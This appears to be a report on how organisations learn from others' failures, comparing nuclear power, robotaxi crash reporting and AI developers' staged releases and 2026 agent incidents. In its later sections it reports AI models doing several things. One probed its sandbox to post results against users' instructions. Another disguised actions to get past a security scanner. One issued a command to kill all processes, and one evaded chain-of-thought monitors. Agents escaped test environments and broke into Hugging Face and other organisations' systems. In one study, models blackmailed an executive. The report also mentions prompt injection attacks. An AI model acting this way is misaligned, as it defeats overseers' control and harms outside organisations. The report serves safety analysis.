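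The reason lies in how the totals grow. The events after an organisation's second failure, up to and including its third, form a run of successes ending in one failure, when the total of successes is highest. Every other run follows the same pattern, except perhaps the last. Within each run, more past successes always seem to lead to failure. When the method combines the runs, it offsets this by making past failures seem to prevent new ones. Because the totals never stop accumulating, the usual tests of statistical significance are also unreliable.

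*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline study, the 2007 railway study and the rocket study among those that used similar methods, but it does not repeat any of them. It applies a corrected method to liver transplants and finds no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failed operations. Its criticism applies most to the claim that an organisation's own failures make it safer, and therefore to the rocket results. The criticism applies less to the finding about varied causes, which doesn't rest on a simple count, and the paper does not directly test what companies learn from one another.

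None of the accident studies gives a value for θ that could go into the model. The only direct estimate, 0.3 for chip makers, measures something else. The evidence on accidents gives fair support to the more limited conclusion that companies learn from others' failures, but unevenly, and more readily when an outside body tells them what to do.

### Nuclear power's confidential exchange

The American nuclear industry built such a body after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Fortunately the reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, then urged the company to give all its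 customers clearer instructions on when to leave the emergency cooling running.

Babcock & Wilcox had not sent those instructions by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open on another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor was near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. About half of the core melted. In the model's terms, the industry had already suffered its first failure, and the manufacturer had worked out the remedy.

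That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belongs to it. Members report events at their plants. INPO's analysts pick out the important ones and send the other members an account with recommendations. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators visit each plant roughly every two years and check whether it has acted on those recommendations. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots has no such inspections.

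INPO cannot fine an operator or shut a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. The visiting team grades the plant, and the industry's chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Even the best-run companies had a reason to help the worst, because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of this belief.

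The exchange is closed to the public. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, for copies of the INPO reports it held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The ruling protected candour among operators, but it also kept outsiders from judging whether INPO was too lenient.

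By some measures, the plants became much more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but usually one or none a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators invested heavily in simulators and better control rooms. As with aviation, there is no comparison group, because every operator joined INPO.

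The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severe assessment, and the company's senior executives left. According to Rees, much of the influence of INPO's private criticism came from the regulator's backing.

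The other episode took place at Davis-Besse, the plant that had provided the unheeded warning in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. Davis-Besse had received the warnings about this kind of corrosion that the industry had been circulating since the 1980s, but had not acted on them, even though INPO had been visiting the plant for two decades.

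### Do different developers' models fail alike?

Sharing lessons works for nuclear operators partly because their reactors are similar. The calculation with four previews also assumed that all four agents had the same fault, so how far it applies to AI depends on how often different developers' models fail in the same way.

Different developers' models often make the same mistakes on test questions. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance would produce. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*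 (2025), that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

Evidence from attacks on AI agents is more relevant to failures such as an agent misusing a password than wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded. Many were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, including models from different developers. So if a company had discovered one of these attacks in a preview and shared it, its competitors could have tested it on their own models the same day.

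Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether 16 models from several developers would make harmful choices without being instructed to. Each model had access to email at an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some other models resorted to it much less often. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so these percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The study still shows that one developer's test can expose the same behaviour in competitors' models.

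Such overlap is likely because developers train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to reward useful behaviour, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Their agents also use the same web browsers, code libraries and office software. The agent incidents of 2026, in which companies found similar failures one after another, are consistent with this.

Other causes of failure are specific to one company. One developer may give its agent access to files that a competitor's agent cannot open, or install a filter that blocks an action before the customer notices. As a result, two models with the same tendency can have very different incident records. In the password case, all four agents might be prone to using any password they find, but they might find it in different ways. Company B could still use company A's test, though its engineers might need to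 plant the password somewhere other than a log file.

None of these studies measured what proportion of failures in real use different developers' models have in common, and they tested models that the developers have since replaced. In the example, each additional tenth of failure types that the models have in common lowers the average miss rate under pooling by about 3.5 percentage points. Estimating that proportion for current agents would require testing each company's models on the failures found in the other companies' previews.

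## Driverless cars: staged rollout with compulsory crash reports

Robotaxi companies expand city by city, so they can learn about their cars' faults while the fleet is small, much as an AI developer does in a limited preview. But US law requires them to report crashes to a regulator, which publishes most of what it receives. Their experience gives some idea of how much companies can learn from their competitors' compulsory reports.

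Sometimes the regulator also controls the stages of a rollout. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight vehicle standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) gives the exemption's limit as 2,500 cars a year for two years. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can expand Zoox's operating authorisations as the technology matures.

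### Who reports, and when

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reported that the agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms. Only companies named in the order have to report crashes, and by 2026 it named 106.

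The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance. An automated driving system does all of the driving in at least some conditions. Driver assistance, as the order uses the term, steers and controls speed at the same time but needs a human driver to stay engaged throughout.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company must consider reporting any crash on a public road if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The deadline depends on what happened:

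| Result of the crash | Which systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Both | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Automated driving only | 5 days |
| Damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or is smaller but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
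| No damage or injury | Neither | No report |

A robotaxi counts as involved in a crash if it contributes to one without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly so that the van behind it swerves into a parked car. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or a lawsuit and has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

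The order doesn't cover near misses. If a robotaxi runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist, the company can study the recording without telling anyone what happened.

Before 2025, companies had one day to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency extended this deadline because companies had complained about needing staff on call at weekends and holidays, and because it often took several days to follow up anyway. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most minor crashes, duplicate reports from several companies about one crash, and monthly statements that there was nothing to report.

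Engadget, citing Reuters, reported in *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order because it required "excessive" data. The Transportation Department kept the order in 2025, but Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version did little about companies that underreport. In May 2026 NHTSA sought to extend the order for another three years without further changes.

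### What competitors can read

NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. To keep part of a narrative secret, a company must bracket the passage and send NHTSA its reasons, which the agency may reject.

Those are the items a competitor would most like to see. If the order applied to coding agents and company A had to report its password incident, the public file might show the date, the kind of system affected and the cost of the damage. The log file that triggered the fault would appear only in the narrative, where company A could bracket it as confidential. The practice tasks that had taught the agent to use stray passwords might not appear at all, because the form is meant to help NHTSA decide which crashes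 to investigate. Most reports take an analyst about 15 minutes to review. Consumer Reports (2026) supported the order's extension but objected that companies could redact critical details.

The reports are more useful for counting crashes. NHTSA expects about 5,400 a year involving automated driving systems and, as a high-end estimate, 3,700 involving driver assistance. But comparisons between companies can mislead. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the figures Engadget took from Reuters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data from them in real time. A company that monitors its cars closely learns of more crashes, so it has to report more.

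The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Some companies named the wrong kind of system in their reports, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the entries.

### Cruise in San Francisco

By late 2024, investigations into crashes at six companies, including General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had drawn on the reports. After a collision in San Francisco in October 2023, what Cruise had and had not shown regulators became a separate issue. A recall followed, and Cruise withdrew its service. By December 2024, General Motors was closing the robotaxi programme.

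The case is a warning to other companies about candour, but it is less clear how much they could learn about their own cars from the public record. The company whose car was involved writes the report required under the order, so competitors see the account it chose to give, which it may have partly redacted. The penalty for an untruthful report helps only if someone discovers what is missing. An aircraft manufacturer has less control over what its competitors learn, because government investigators write the accident report.

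### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies rarely share more than the order requires. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). Each worked with data from crashes and near-crashes at a different organisation. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in organisations that specialise in automated driving. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes.

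All twelve thought sharing would be useful. One described the waste in the San Francisco Bay Area, where test cars from many companies record the same streets over and over. The twelve also thought companies could overcome the usual objections. Most companies already blur faces to protect privacy, for example, and they have ways to reduce the amount of data they need to move. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

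The interviewees were more worried about what a competitor could infer from the data. Crash recordings can reveal how a company defines danger, how it builds its models, where its cars fail and who might be legally liable. One interviewee's team, for instance, used a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor that received the team's labelled recordings could copy the idea.

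Companies also spend heavily to find the useful moments in their recordings. One had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. An engineering manager described going through images that the company's model had got wrong, working out why, adding images of similar scenes to the training set and testing the model again. If the company shared the added images, a competitor whose model made the same mistake could fix it with much less work. Another interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem could be the first to sell the solution.

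As a result, companies make little use of one another's experience. The United States has a voluntary partnership for pooling road safety data, PARTS, similar to ASIAS in aviation. But none of the twelve interviewees reported using safety-critical data from outside sources to design their vehicles.

Some interviewees were open to sharing in other ways. One company was working on federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model, each using its own data without showing it to the others. Several interviewees were more willing to share with universities. Doing so could improve a company's reputation while exposing less to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest that companies contribute dangerous road scenarios to a shared simulator while keeping their driving models private.

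That last proposal resembles giving company B the planted-password test without the details of company A's training. It would spread the most useful part of a lesson and leave out much of what companies want to protect. Some of the conflict would remain, because several interviewees said that working out which situations are dangerous can be harder than finding a solution, and a company that contributes a scenario gives its competitors the result of that work.

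The researchers found their twelve interviewees through personal contacts, so these people may have been more open than others in the industry. The study also covers only Western views. Most interviewees were engineers, researchers or technical managers rather than the lawyers and senior executives who might have to approve an exchange. The study is therefore better evidence of what crash data can reveal than of how companies decide whether to share it.

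### Warning the whole industry

A regulator can also pass on a lesson without releasing anyone's data. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about a pattern of cars interfering with emergency services. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reported that the letter named no companies and asked for proposed solutions by the end of the month.

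The letter worked somewhat like a de-identified report. A developer whose cars had never come across a fire now knew to test them with smoke and flares. Crash reports alone would probably not have revealed the whole pattern, because blocking an ambulance without causing a collision is not a reportable crash.

Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo, the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides, had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The company had expanded in stages, but these faults remained when its fleet reached thousands of vehicles. Other companies could read about the hazards and test their own cars, but the recall repaired only Waymo's.

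Compulsory reporting has therefore helped NHTSA decide what to investigate, and those investigations can lead to recalls. It has also given the public crash counts and a rough way to compare companies. It has done much less to help companies share what they learn about the causes of crashes, test scenarios and repairs.

NHTSA now wants to supply the test scenarios itself. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, plans to define what a driverless car must be able to do and set tests for it. A consortium called ASCEND will have $5 million over three years to gather data for the standards. If one of the tests involves a stopped school bus, every company covered by the standard will have to pass it, including those whose cars have never failed to stop for one. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also asked Congress for national data-sharing initiatives. Developers had about three weeks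 to answer the July letter, whereas Morrison aims to finish the new requirements by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029.

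## What AI developers have published from staged releases, from GPT-2 to restricted previews

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish from their staged releases, whereas robotaxi companies must report serious crashes. Since 2019, AI developers have made very different choices. Their accounts can be compared by asking what the developer learned, whom it told, how soon, and whether another developer could act on it.

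### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the company began calling its approach a "staged release" only in May. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights:

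| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts written by all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a model-sharing agreement for others to copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and code for detecting GPT-2's writing |

While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it worked with four research groups. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in it, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect its writing with statistical methods.

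The sharing agreement required partners to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. Partners could not pass the model to anyone else, and they accepted unlimited liability while OpenAI's was tightly capped. They also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues included research from Cornell and Middlebury in the November report, so other developers could read the testers' findings as well as OpenAI's conclusions.

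A developer that picks its testers and approves their papers controls much of what others learn. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies and got it to write propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest version's writing about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for a detector to be used alone. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts on a website.

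By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the caution had worked or that it had been unnecessary. OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, because it had been watching public forums, where skilled propagandists were unlikely to discuss their plans.

Other researchers could also test GPT-2 themselves. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built a similar model, GROVER, which could both write fake news and detect it. The team tested GROVER's detection on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. Middlebury's researchers then found that GROVER was much worse at recognising text from GPT-2 after they had trained GPT-2 on extremist material. The release of GPT-2 had helped researchers find a weakness in another developer's safeguard within the same year.

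### GPT-2's critics and imitators

Many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) took the company's concerns more seriously but estimated that another organisation could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. Howard did not reach a verdict on withholding GPT-2. It would give the public a couple of months to prepare, but a government that wanted to spread propaganda could easily afford its own version, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

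Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had helped recreate GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to achieve much, but said the release might set a useful precedent.

In November 2019, OpenAI said it hoped GPT-2 would be a useful "test case" for developers of future powerful models. Some developers had already followed its example. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the GROVER team had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as models already public. Salesforce published its own language model with an analysis of the possible effects on society, after trying out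 a review process that OpenAI and others were developing through the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group.

These developers adopted OpenAI's way of releasing a model. OpenAI gave no example of a developer changing a model itself because of OpenAI's findings. The findings mostly concerned what people might do with convincing text, and GPT-2 could not run commands or use passwords it came across, so there was less for another developer to fix.

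### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI now calls its broader approach iterative deployment, meaning that it releases systems in stages and learns from their use. The reasoning in its GPT-2 report and in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can be broken down into six premises. Some of them assume that lessons travel, though over different distances:

1. **Tests miss things.** No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real use. This premise does not require anyone to share a lesson.
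2. **Early failures are manageable.** If few people have access and the developer monitors them closely, it can pause or roll back the system before much harm occurs. This does not require sharing either.
3. **The developer can learn from a failure.** Its staff can turn what went wrong into new tests, training and safeguards. The lesson must travel from the people using the system to the people building it.
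4. **The lesson still applies at the next stage.** OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 relied on this. The lesson must survive the move to a more capable model.
5. **Society uses the time to adapt.** Researchers can work on defences, and the public can learn to be more sceptical. People outside the company must find out what the system can do.
6. **Other developers face the same problems.** OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it hoped sharing its experience would help the field prepare. The lesson must reach competitors.

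A company that told outsiders nothing could still satisfy the first four premises. They support the claim that staged rollout makes a developer's own products safer. The claim that it helps society adapt needs more than these premises, especially during a limited preview. OpenAI expressed a hope about competitors but made no commitment about what it would share or when.

The premise that failures will be manageable is also questionable. Having fewer users does not necessarily limit the damage, since an agent that gets onto the internet can affect people who never agreed to take part. The forum post *Staged release* argues that staging adds little while each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, but will matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. But at that point, a failure in the first stage could be much more serious.

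### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a limited preview in which eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July.

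The partners' contracts initially made it harder to warn outsiders. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained to Anthropic that a non-disclosure agreement prevented partners from telling other organisations about serious vulnerabilities. He wrote that a hospital with access to Mythos should be able to alert smaller hospitals that relied on similar software. His office published the letter in a press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

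Anthropic disputed part of this. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the company said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but acknowledged that its contracts contained confidentiality terms. Partners had asked for these terms because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried about being targeted by attackers. In May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

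Anthropic published an initial update on 22 May, 45 days into the project. Its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and here it gave more detail:

| Open-source vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
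| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Another developer can learn something about the model's mistakes from these figures. About one in ten of the flaws people checked was not real, and more than a third did not deserve their high or critical rating. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had so little time to write patches.

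Anthropic withheld the technical details of most vulnerabilities because attackers could exploit them before users had updated their software. It cited the software industry's convention of waiting to publish details until 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. For many of the flaws it had found before the launch, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its description of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

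In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic also published a ledger of its disclosures on 22 May, but Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, wrote that Anthropic did not update the ledger until the project was nearly five months old.

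The May update partly met Anthropic's promise by reporting results well before the deadline. But the company called it an initial update and said much more detail would follow once users had installed the patches. On 19 November, its project page did not mention a separate 90-day report. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the original partners had been sharing information and best practices with one another, but gave no examples. In October Anthropic began moving members into a wider programme for security professionals.

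Security teams got material they could use. Anthropic offered qualifying customers the instructions and software that it and its partners had built for finding flaws, and Cisco published the specification for a system similar to its own. Rival AI developers learned much less about how Mythos Preview behaved. The May update did not report whether the model had ever broken a limit while working for a partner. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within six to twelve months, which left little time for lessons about the model's behavior to reach them.

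### A paused deployment inside OpenAI

OpenAI published a more useful account of a model's failures in July 2026. The model could work on a problem for hours or days without help and had disproved a mathematical conjecture about two months earlier. OpenAI had let only a limited group of its staff use it, and paused access after they saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the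 task.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor long tasks from start to finish, because each step could look acceptable when the result was not.

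OpenAI then built tests from the failures it had seen. It had found that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity.

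In one of the missed actions, when a computer stopped responding, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect. Developers seldom report such near misses, and this one gives engineers at other companies an obvious test to run on their own agents.

Company B could also base tests on the rest of OpenAI's account. It could give its agent two conflicting instructions about where to post a result, block the forbidden route and see whether the agent tries to get round the block. It could also check whether its agent forgets instructions during long tasks. OpenAI did not say how many incidents had occurred, when it had paused access, how many situations it replayed or what share of bad actions its safeguards caught. Without this information, company B cannot tell how long it would have to run its agent before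 expecting a similar failure.

The account appeared on 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI had restored limited access, so other developers had to wait until the company had finished its repairs. The model's solution to the speedrun spread more quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission from GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also produced an entry that built on the technique, in a trial by the company Prime Intellect, before OpenAI explained how the technique had got out.

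### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with a wider release to follow "in the coming days". According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of "alpha testers" would have full access to its cybersecurity abilities.

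Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described delays to the model's development and the tests it had passed. One test was based on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never targeted them.

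The test was based on an incident, and other developers could imitate it. A company could give its own agent difficult tasks, place decoys nearby and count how often the agent goes for them. The result is weaker evidence about how Astra will behave elsewhere, because the test covers one kind of temptation in a simulated setting.

On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a larger simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the overview also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading these notes, and Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Competitors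 that rely on the same method now have a reason to check whether their own newer models have become harder to monitor.

OpenAI based both publications on its own tests and on attempts by hired or invited testers to defeat the safeguards. Neither included anything that the Daybreak organisations or the alpha testers had found in ordinary work, but those users had had little time to find anything by 3 September. GPT-2's partners had months to study the larger versions, and OpenAI published some of their research before or alongside the final release.

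### What system cards and post-mortems leave out

Developers now publish most of their safety findings in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe their tests, weaknesses and safeguards. GPT-2 had an early version called a model card, which covered its biases. A post-mortem is an account of a particular failure and its repair, such as the one OpenAI wrote about its long-running model. The published accounts of the four cases differ in what they offer another developer:

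| Case | When the public learned | What another developer could use | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Over nine months, during the release | Sample texts, detection code and partners' research | Misuse outside public view |
| Mythos Preview | After 45 days, in summary | Error rates and some security tools | Most technical details, and any account of the model's conduct at partners |
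| OpenAI's long-running model | Several weeks after access resumed | Descriptions of failures, and ideas for training and monitoring | Numbers of incidents and near misses |
| GPT-6 Astra | By launch day | Designs for tests, and a warning about monitoring | Findings from early customers |

Test results are the easiest findings to publish, because a developer can state them in a sentence and compare them with the previous model's. Competitors would learn more from session logs, including what an agent tried before it got past a barrier and which warning signs came first. The July post described only a few episodes from such logs.

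OpenAI also listed the fixes it had kept but none that it had tried and abandoned. If company A had first tried to fix its password fault by adding a line to the agent's instructions, and the agent had ignored it, knowing that could keep company B from releasing its agent with the same useless fix. OpenAI gave no count of near misses either.

Some of the developers' reasons for withholding information are persuasive. Publishing an unpatched flaw could help attackers, as Anthropic argued, though this is less of a concern once users have installed the patch. Partners who fear becoming targets might refuse to join a preview without a promise of confidentiality. Safety tools can also be misused. OpenAI acknowledged that people could use its GPT-2 detector to make machine-written text harder to detect, but it released the code anyway to support research.

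Other reasons have more to do with how companies work. OpenAI said in August 2019 that conversations with other laboratories were difficult because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because it was unclear whom to contact at each organisation or what process to follow when discussing unreleased research. Companies can solve the second problem by naming contacts and agreeing on a procedure, but competitors would still gain from whatever a company disclosed.

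None of this fully explains why OpenAI left the number of incidents out of its July post, and the company gave no reason. An attacker would learn little from knowing whether a model had left its sandbox three times or thirty, and OpenAI had already described the failures themselves.

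## The AI agent incidents of 2026: similar failures found company by company

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their agents had exceeded the limits of a test or training exercise and interfered with other organisations' websites and computer systems. Most of these incidents happened before any customer rollout, so staged release could not have caught them. But because the failures were similar and many of the dates are public, they still show how one company's failure can help another find its own.

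A limited preview might have missed these failures even if it had come first. When companies test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they often switch off some of its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Preview customers normally use the model with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour the company found in testing.

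### The events and their dates

Cells are empty where no date is firmly established.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When those affected found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's incident during a test | May | | | September |
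| OpenAI's agents edited a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the public | | Early September |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By mid-October |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's models entered a real website during a test | | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
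| Models from OpenAI and another developer exceeded their limits in a UK government test | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | | By 4 August |
| Meta's model left an outside tester's environment | | | | August |
| An OpenAI agent left a closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | | | By 25 September |
| Anthropic's further incidents | | | | October |
| Agents in a Trajectory Labs test attacked Epoch AI's website | From 20 October | | During the attack | November |

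OpenAI considers the Hugging Face break-in its most severe incident. It was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped a closed environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Bailey (2026) recounts in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly five days later that its models were responsible. By the end of the month OpenAI had found that its agents had also entered four accounts on other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

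Anthropic's three incidents also occurred in hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the invented target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one.

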